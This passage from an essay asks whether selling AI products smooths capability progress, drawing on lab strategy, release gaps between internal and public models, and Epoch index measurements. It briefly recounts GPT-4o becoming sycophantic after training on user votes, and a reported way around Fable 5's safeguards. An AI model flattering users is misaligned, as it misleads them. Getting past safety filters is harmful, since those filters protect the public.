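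Customers also show a developer what to fix. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company later explained that the votes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. That December its chief executive, Sam Altman, still wanted "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Users can vote only on answers that a model already gives, so their votes can't favor an ability that no model has shown. But when users complain that an assistant forgets what they taught it last week, they are describing a research problem that quick fixes are unlikely to solve.

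Release deadlines favour gains that are nearly certain. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, a former OpenAI employee described a "cut-throat race" among companies that want the best model every quarter. Suppose one kind of project takes a quarter and has a 90 percent chance of making a model 5 percent better, while another takes six quarters and has a one in three chance of making it 100 percent better. Over eighteen months, six short projects would improve the model by about 30 percent on average, and the long one by about 33 percent. A developer with no customers might choose the long project, but one that has to match a rival every quarter probably won't, because it would have nothing new to sell for eighteen months and a two in three chance of having nothing at the end.

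Large developers can run incremental and long-shot projects at once, so the pressure toward small improvements shows up in how they divide computing power. In Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed ranking about 300 research projects and deciding which ones get computing power. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI often refused requests for it from researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Even if no one cancels a long-shot project, it can stay on the list for years with too little computing power.

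### The code red of December 2025

Managers can also move people to a product directly. On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He wanted more resources for ChatGPT and put off other work, including advertising, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also lists autonomous agents among the delayed projects. Staff had daily calls, and some temporarily changed teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions, all of which a company can pursue without a new idea. At a Fortune (2025) conference the following week, chief operating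 officer Brad Lightcap described a push for faster improvement in "focus areas within the models".

The code red is good evidence that managers can redirect staff quickly, but weak evidence that research suffered. Much of the movement was from one product to another, since advertising and agents are products too. The delay to advertising was short, and OpenAI began testing it early in 2026. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, ten days after the memo, in which Altman had already told staff that a new reasoning model beat Gemini 3 in the company's own evaluations. Training a frontier model takes much longer than ten days, so the code red can have contributed little to GPT-5.2.

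In the Financial Times report, ten current and former employees described a longer shift of resources at OpenAI from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The teams behind its video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which had been using a lot of computing. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other high-productivity uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sora was itself a product, so OpenAI seems to have favoured language models for chat and code over everything else it did, whether or not the rest was for sale.

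The clearest case of exploratory work losing out is Jerry Tworek's, who left OpenAI in January 2026. He had led its work on reasoning models, which go through a problem step by step before answering, and The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* places him in the core group behind the first of them, o1 and o3. He wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff.

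But the dispute was partly scientific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. A laboratory with no customers would also turn down projects its chief scientist didn't believe in.

Chen rejected the newspaper's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's computing and investment, with hundreds of projects that looked beyond any single product, and that releasing products improved the science by speeding up feedback. His claims could be true even if the former employees were right about everything, because work on a larger language model is foundational research and also serves ChatGPT. No developer publishes a more useful figure, the share of research computing that goes to projects outside the main model line, before and after a company comes under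 pressure.

Counting departures is a poor way to tell whether selling products steers research toward small improvements. The Financial Times linked two other exits to OpenAI's change of strategy, but one person had worked on protecting users' mental health and the other on economic research, so neither had lost an exploratory project like Tworek's. Researchers also leave companies that sell no products. Daniel Gross, for example, left Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, for Meta in 2025.

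### What cancer trials show about waiting

Public registers list drug companies' trials, so economists can study which projects the companies prefer, which nobody can yet do in the same way for AI. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams did this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Companies usually patent a drug before testing it on patients, so the tests use up part of the patent's 20 years. A trial normally has to show that patients live longer, so it ends sooner when the patients are sicker. The paper cites a trial for prostate cancer that had spread, which followed patients for about 13 months, and one for prostate cancer that had not spread, which followed them for about nine years. A company with two equally good drugs could therefore sell the one for the sicker patients for roughly eight more years before its patent ran out.

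The economists used the US National Cancer Institute's register of trials from 1973 to 2011 to compare the number of trials for each type and stage of cancer with its survival rate. Where five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer trials. The register held roughly 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had come back and only about 500 trials of ways to prevent cancer.

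Two comparisons count against the explanation that companies were working where patients' need was greatest. The pattern was much stronger among company-funded trials than among publicly funded ones. It was also much weaker for blood cancers such as leukaemia, where regulators had long accepted blood and bone-marrow tests as evidence that a drug works, so companies didn't have to wait to see how long patients lived. Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long projects.

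AI developers rely little on patents, but a short time on the market has a similar effect. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-5 as its main model long before the model could repay the cost of its research. The result for blood cancers is more encouraging, because AI researchers also have an early test. They can often find out within days whether an idea helps a small model, so a long project can get more computing as it shows results at each stage. The bias toward small improvements should be weakest for ideas that can be tested this way, and strongest for ideas that work only at great expense or that improve something no current test measures.

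The study shows only that companies prefer quick projects, and a quick project can still produce a large step. A developer with enough chips can train a much bigger model in a few months.

### Releasing in steps on purpose

Developers give a non-commercial reason for frequent releases. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment means releasing successive systems so that the company and society can adjust step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker versions first makes it less likely that people will have only one chance to get it right.

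OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It had once pictured AGI as a single discontinuous moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress happens that way, developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, which it published in full in 2019, nine months after announcing it. The company now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the one people are already using.

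The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a similar argument to Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025. He couldn't think of another engineering field in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them.

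None of this is independent evidence that steps will be small. Iterative deployment is sensible if capability advances continuously, because developers can learn much about the next system from the current one only in that case. According to the smoothing argument, selling successive systems causes this continuous advance. Relying on both arguments is circular, because it means assuming gradual progress to justify the releases that are supposed to cause it.

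The safety and commercial reasons usually support the same release, so they are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. A company can learn from use without charging users or timing releases around competitors, but selling requires payment and depends heavily on timing. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o fits the safety reason, since public use exposed a fault that the company's own checks had let through. The fault came partly from training on customers' votes, though, so commercial motives probably contributed. The release of GPT-5.2, 23 days after Gemini 3, is easier to explain commercially. The difference will matter most if a company comes to think its next system is too dangerous to release or too valuable to share.

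### Companies that chose not to sell

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to attempt a straight shot. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). When Patel asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race, in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because powerful AI could take a long time to arrive, and because there was a lot of value in having the best AI out in the world for people to see. Over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it so hard to imagine systems they have never seen.

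Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. SSI might offer a finished system to a few users and then to more, so society would meet it in stages, but the capability on sale could still jump on the first day, from what competitors offered to what SSI had built. That jump would be somewhat smaller if superintelligence resembled what Sutskever imagines, a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Part of the growth in capability would then happen after release, in public view.

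Sutskever thinks people overestimate the disadvantage of selling nothing. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion when he spoke with Patel. Other companies had raised far more, he said, but they spend much of it on serving customers, on engineers and salespeople, and on research into product features. Patel replied that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone, without serving, at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever answered that competitors divide their computing among many more projects. But $3 billion spread over three years is at most a fifth of OpenAI's yearly figure, so his plan depends on good ideas needing little computing to test, which he thinks is often the case. The image-recognition program AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language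 models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment, or about two modern ones by his estimate.

Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026, and SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a first model might be close. By mid-November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 8 percent, and the chance that nothing would appear by the end of 2028 at 42 percent.

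Nobody outside SSI can tell from its silence whether its research is going well. But its funding shows that investors will put billions into a company with no product, which weakens the claim that each step has to be sold before anyone can attempt the next. Those billions are still small compared with frontier developers' budgets. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than SSI had raised since its founding. With so much less money, SSI could skip the intermediate steps only if what's missing is mostly an idea rather than more computing.

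Other companies that raised large sums for research have moved toward products. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer, before it had anything to sell. By October it was offering developers a tool for customising existing models, and in July 2026 it released its first model for broad use (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Yann LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs, which wants to build AI that learns how the physical world works. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months as an ordinary startup might.

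OpenAI opened in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and sold nothing until 2020. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing than it could raise as a charity. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had a parent company to fund it, as Waymo did. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google forgave a £1.1 billion debt that year. Its researchers produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, each far ahead of earlier programs in its field, as we would expect if not having to serve customers allows larger steps. But both fields were small and had few serious competitors, so the same people might have made similar jumps under a different owner. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and gave the combined group the job of building Gemini.

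### One model under every product

Even where customers steer research, they may have little effect on the size of capability steps, because developers build nearly everything on one general model. Sutskever told Patel that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes it better at everything "more or less uniformly". Money from coding customers therefore pays for training that also improves the model at medicine, law and chemistry, whether or not anyone is paying for those.

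Cautious research can also produce big steps. Training the same kind of model with ten times the computing power takes money and careful engineering but no daring ideas, and it may add more capability than a year of exploratory work. One person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times that the company now treats language models as an engineering problem and is "eking out really big gains" that way. So commercial pressure may make the next model easier to predict without making the step to it smaller.

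Sales put some limit on how far a developer can scale up at once. OpenAI explains in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it has to commit to computing years in advance but releases the capital in instalments as demand appears. A developer that follows this rule can't scale far beyond what its customers demand. But the limit is loose, because capacity sometimes exceeds usage, as OpenAI admits, and the spare chips are then available for a larger training run than current sales would justify.

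OpenAI's history is a good counterexample to the claim that products crowd out ambitious research. The company was already selling ChatGPT when it bet on reasoning models, and Tworek helped make that bet work. Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) describes it as one of the company's biggest. OpenAI now favours programmers most among its customers, and AI research consists largely of programming. Chen described the company's long-term goal as an automated researcher. If coding customers are moving OpenAI toward that goal, selling products may eventually make research faster and the steps larger, contrary to the smoothing argument.

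### The idea beside the funded path

Yudkowsky's concern about research direction would remain even if sales kept the main path smooth, because the decisive idea might come from somewhere else. In the September 2021 exchange with Christiano, he accepted that a slightly worse AI usually exists before the better one, but thought it often didn't matter, because the worse one wasn't the exciting result that made a company's board decide to spend $100 million on scaling up.

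Two months later, in November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a real example. EfficientZero was a new program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program, would have needed about four times as many frames. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano wasn't much surprised, because few people had worked on the problem and it had almost no economic value. He also guessed that earlier years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the same excuse could apply to AGI, since the research that leads to it might also be something few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier.

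He then asked whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" of Christiano's view that world-changing AI must come from mainstream research at the profitable forefront. Christiano said something like that definitely was. He didn't require the winning method to already be the most profitable way of doing anything. If a method came within a factor of four of being useful, he expected investors to invest heavily in it on speculation, so that by the time it mattered, far more people would be working on it than worked on language models in 2021. He said that big AI applications arising from clever insights in uncrowded fields would count against his view.

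In an earlier conversation, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues had debated why crowding should prevent surprises. Christiano argued that important technology generally takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards draw in more people to do it. Yudkowsky agreed about the work, but said that groups of core researchers often don't scale well past about 50 people, and that there isn't always an earlier system that can do much of the same job. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, objected more basically that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts that nobody has discovered. If physics had made atomic bombs easy to build, a lone scientist might have built one, however much governments would have paid for it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that discoveries with immediate large effects are rare in every field, so he would start from a probability of about 5 percent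 and raise it only for a specific reason. The reason he had in mind was that general intelligence might differ in kind from what neural networks do, but he doubted this. Yudkowsky and Bensinger thought human beings already showed how much one general ability could do.

Since 2021, revenue and investment have largely followed the pattern Christiano expected. The products that earn the most come from the most crowded line of research, and speculative investors now fund the alternatives too. The Information reported that Tworek was seeking up to $1 billion for his own company within weeks of leaving OpenAI. OpenAI lost about $540 million in all of 2022, so some of the alternatives now have more money than the main line of research had then. Continual learning, which Tworek and Sutskever both care about, would be worth a fortune to anyone who could sell it, so ideas in that area are unlikely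 to be neglected.

Sutskever said that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", and that there were now more companies than ideas. A subject can remain neglected despite large investments if most of the money pays for the same experiments. Checking for this requires looking at how different the funded projects are, as well as how much they raise, though secretive companies like SSI make that difficult.

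The history of the transformer suggests how a small group's idea becomes a large advance. Google researchers developed it for translation, which was already an important use of AI rather than a neglected area. It still took three years and far more computing to get from their paper to GPT-3. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Outsiders could see signs of progress at each stage.

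An equally good idea might take less than three years to scale up now. In 2017 nobody had a computer big enough to train GPT-3. Today's developers have bought or rented huge numbers of chips to serve customers and train their current models, and they could move many of them to a new method within weeks. So although products make progress on the main path gradual, they have also paid for the chips that could let a different approach advance suddenly. How suddenly would depend on how much the new method improved with scale, which nobody could know before trying it.

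## How to check whether labs release what they have built

A developer that moved its chips to a better method might have a far stronger model within months, and outsiders would learn of it only when the company released the model or announced a result. The smoothing argument assumes that developers release what they build. If they don't, a record of small product launches is a poor guide to the systems inside the labs.

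### The prototype dispute

In their September 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype, and expected prototypes to be much more advanced than anything ready for sale. In one scenario he sketched, customers never see any of the systems involved. DeepMind uses one on a dozen internal experiments, some of them to help build smaller AIs. It then sets the next generation to work on itself, likes the result and gives it ten times the computing power.

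Christiano said he didn't "really buy the 'weird powerful prototype'". He wanted precedents of prototypes that had gone straight from doing nothing to doing something important. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that starts working only once somebody tells its builders about a missing training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it doesn't happen to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already found the easy gains. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of the steps depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

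If release decisions set the size of the steps, as that remark suggests, then smooth progress inside a laboratory doesn't guarantee smooth progress outside it. The two men had already run into this problem when discussing Codex. When Yudkowsky said that it had popped into existence at a high level, he was comparing it with coding assistants that people could already use, not with OpenAI's earlier prototypes. Codex could be a large step compared with those assistants but a small one compared with the prototypes.

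Yudkowsky was thinking of systems that are not ready to sell, but a company can also decide not to sell a system that is ready. With language models, unreadiness explains less of the gap between what labs have built and what they have released than it would with aeroplanes, because employees use a new model through much the same chat windows and coding agents as customers do. Most of the gap that outsiders could see in 2026 came from companies deciding not to sell systems that were ready.

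### Estimating the gap from outside

The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, measured in capability or in time. Either measure can be converted into the other. If the internal model scores 6 points higher on a test than the public one, and public scores have been rising by 12 points a year, the gap is six months. Internal scores are hard to get because a developer has little reason to publish one for a model it doesn't plan to sell.

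Dates are easier to find. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks when it comes out, and some also publish risk reports that cover models in internal use. The time from first internal use to public release is the simplest measure of the gap between building a model and releasing it. It can overstate the gap, because employees often start with an unfinished version that improves before release. It can also understate it if the count starts from the announcement, which may come weeks after employees began using the model.

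Results that a company credits to an unreleased model set a lower bound on what the model can do, but they don't show how much computing power each result took or how many attempts failed. Researchers can later measure the gap between unreleased and public models by checking how long it took before customers could buy a model that did as well on the same test. This works only if strong models still score differently on that test.

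### Mythos and Model 2

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best case to study because much of their timeline is public. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In a risk report on this first version, Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work, while certain customers had limited preview access.

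On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). The two are versions of one model. Fable has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, and Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
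|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic reveals Mythos Preview | Staff and selected customers |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everybody (Fable), approved users (Mythos) |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both under a US order | No customers |
| June 26 | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some organisations | Those organisations |
| Early July | Fable 5 returns | Everybody |
| August 14 | Anthropic discloses the stronger Model 2 | Staff |
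| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everybody (Fable), approved users (Mythos) |

The gap between the April announcement and June 9 was six to ten weeks. This is a minimum, since employees had the model before the announcement. The gap in capability was large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described the jump from Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, to Mythos Preview as "several release cycles big".

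A government can also widen the gap, as the June suspension shows. Anthropic received a national security directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* (2026). The company thought the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic added new safeguards and announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that both models were coming back. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, counts twenty days off the market and adds that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

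Model 2 is a better test, because Anthropic never planned to sell it. The company's August risk report, published on August 14, covered the period to July 15 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026)), so employees were probably using Model 2 by mid-July. Customers still had nothing like it a month later. If Fable 5.2 is at least as capable, which seems likely though Anthropic has not shown it, customers caught up by November 9 at the latest, 117 days after July 15. The gap was therefore between one and four months. Customers could buy Fable 5.1 by September, so the true figure may be near the middle.

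This capability gap was much smaller than the one in April. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but not a jump like the one to Mythos Preview. A spokesperson told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions the company trains with no intention of releasing (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A laboratory will always have a few unreleased models, so the existence of one is not evidence that it is hiding a large advance.

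Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Without working tests, a developer can't measure its release gap precisely, and neither can outsiders who rely on its reports.

The gap between what labs have built and what they release also varies by subject. In July, a programmer building a website with Fable 5 had nearly everything that Mythos 5 could offer, but a security researcher without approval had much less because Fable's filters blocked that work. A claim that a model has been released should therefore specify who can use it and for what, and even those terms may not match practice. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

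### Results from models nobody can buy

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

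These results show that OpenAI had a model that was very strong at mathematics and that customers couldn't use. They don't show how far ahead it was of GPT-6, which was already on sale. Testing GPT-6 on only the 372 problems the unreleased model solved would exaggerate the difference. If GPT-6 were equally good and also solved 372 of the 4,000 problems, but only half of those were the same ones, it would score 186 on the published list and look half as capable. A fair comparison would test GPT-6 on all 4,000 problems, including those the unreleased model failed, with the same prompts and the same amount of computing.

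Later models can also help measure the delay before release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 six weeks after the manuscripts. If GPT-6.2 does as well as the unreleased model on the full set, the delay was at most six weeks plus however long OpenAI had been using the unreleased model before the manuscripts came out.

Some results from unreleased models become public only when companies choose to disclose them. At the end of November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours as overblown. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and withheld their methods.

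The announcement came an unknown amount of time after the capability was developed. But two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other. This is evidence, from systems that customers can't see, against a single laboratory having a prototype years ahead of the rest.

### What pushes a developer to release

An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars of computing bills due in 2027. Competition makes waiting expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month until a rival four months behind matched it. A two-month delay would lose half of the $4 billion the developer could have earned. A four-month delay would lose all of it and might also lose customers to the rival. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei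 describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a four-month lead is plausible.

Recruitment can encourage or discourage release. Researchers tend to want jobs at the company with the best models, and they can judge only the models they have seen. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them, and says those companies soon took an interest in it. If holding back a dangerous model attracts staff, recruitment gives labs a reason not to release it.

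### What pushes a developer to hold back

Fear of misuse has been the most visible reason for labs to restrict or delay models in 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But OpenAI was selling Astra by the end of September. The delay lasted only weeks, perhaps because a company can filter out dangerous requests and sell the model for other uses.

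A shortage of computing power can lead a developer to keep even a safe model internal. Very large models cost more to serve, and the developer may get more value from using one to generate training data for a smaller model. Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 to generate data. If some of that data went into the models that customers buy, part of Model 2's ability reached the public even though the company never released it, and the gap between internal and public capability was smaller than the dates suggest.

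Releasing a model also lets competitors copy it through distillation, in which they collect its answers and train a cheaper model on them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that Fable 5's filters targeted distillation alongside hacking and biology research. No filter is perfect, so a lab can only be sure of preventing distillation by not selling access to the model.

Of the reasons to keep a model private, its value for internal use is the most likely to grow. A company can usually sell a model and also use it for research, so this value alone doesn't justify secrecy. It does when computing power is scarce, or when selling the model would speed up rivals' research as much as the company's own. For example, a coding model that makes AI researchers twice as productive is worth more to a laboratory that has it alone. A developer who believed that AI was about to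 automate AI research might therefore give up substantial revenue to keep the model private. Yudkowsky also mentioned that, to avoid unwelcome attention, a company may hide a system that is alarming but not yet powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage.

### The November pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several decisions that news reports often treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts on its developers' intentions. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

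Pausing release widens the release gap by a month for every month of the pause, if work inside the company continues at its usual speed. A three-month pause would turn a gap of one to four months into one of four to seven. Delaying training slows internal progress and so narrows the gap, but probably by very little, because research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

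The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimates that adopting it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

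In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new model brings another, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who thinks the company should stop altogether, assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Even if all capability research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

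After 14 days, Anthropic's researchers can use a new model to help build the next one, while the public may have to wait much longer. If so, the company would keep its own progress close to its normal speed, but customers would no longer see the intermediate steps, which is awkward for the smoothing argument.

It is uncertain how long Anthropic could afford to pause releases. Its newest models earn most of its revenue, and a pause until summer would leave it selling models that are unusually old by current standards. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening after the announcement, although one morning's trading doesn't show how the shares would move after two quarters without a new model.

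### Smooth inside, sudden outside, and the reverse

A rival's releases limit how sudden a withheld model can look. Suppose a developer improves its best model by one point a month but releases nothing for a year. With no competitors, customers get a 12-point jump when it finally releases. If a rival is two months behind and releases every three months, its public models reach 1 point in month 3, 4 points in month 6 and 7 points in month 9. Customers then move up by only 5 points when the first developer releases its 12-point model.

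One company's secrecy causes a large public jump only if that company is well ahead. Amodei says American companies are rarely far ahead of one another, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as adding that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped releasing models, Chinese releases would still show the public roughly where the frontier had been a year earlier.

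The reverse case is a sudden advance inside a laboratory that reaches the public gradually. Mythos is a partial example. The jump from Opus 4.6 was several releases' worth of progress, but it went first to staff, then to selected customers, and then to everyone in a form that refused some kinds of work. A company could stretch this process much further by limiting how long the model works on each task, or by selling a series of smaller models trained on its answers, each a little better than the last. Its products would then appear to improve in small steps. Such a release may well be safer for users, but it would mislead anyone relying on public products for warning, because the laboratory would have made its leap before the first of them went on sale.

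Competition protects the public from withheld models only while companies decide separately what to release. Parekh reports that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. An agreement that slowed training and release together would leave the gap between what companies have built and what they have released about the same. If it slowed only release, the gap would widen at every company at once, and no rival's product would give the public an idea of how far the others had got.

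Evaluators working inside the companies could measure what outsiders cannot. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If the evaluators published the date on which staff started using each new model, including models the company never sold, outsiders could calculate the time between internal use and release for those that were released.

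## How to measure the size of the steps and find their cause

Improvements between models are easier to compare in months of progress than in test points, because a gain of five points may be trivial on one test and enormous on another. Dividing the gain by the usual yearly pace gives the time that much progress would normally take, which can be compared with the time that actually passed. The time customers waited for a model doesn't by itself show how much better it is than the one before. AI Impacts uses this method to measure discontinuities, and it also works for ordinary releases.

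### A step on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one scale. Epoch assumes that a model with capability C scores about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores, so Epoch can place a model on the scale even if it has scores on only some of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

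Epoch AI calculates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Earlier kinds of model had improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, released 67 days later on November 9, scored 174. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take 4.3 months. This one took 2.2 months, so the step was about twice the size expected at that pace.

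Comparing Fable 5.2 with the trend line instead of the previous record gives a similar answer. Epoch's line, fitted to records up to June 2026, reaches 168 in the week Fable 5.2 came out. The model scored six points higher, which puts it about five months of progress ahead. Its score was also at the top of the range, 164.5 to 174.1, in which Epoch expected nine out of ten new records to fall. AI Impacts looks for large discontinuities equal to ten years or more of progress.

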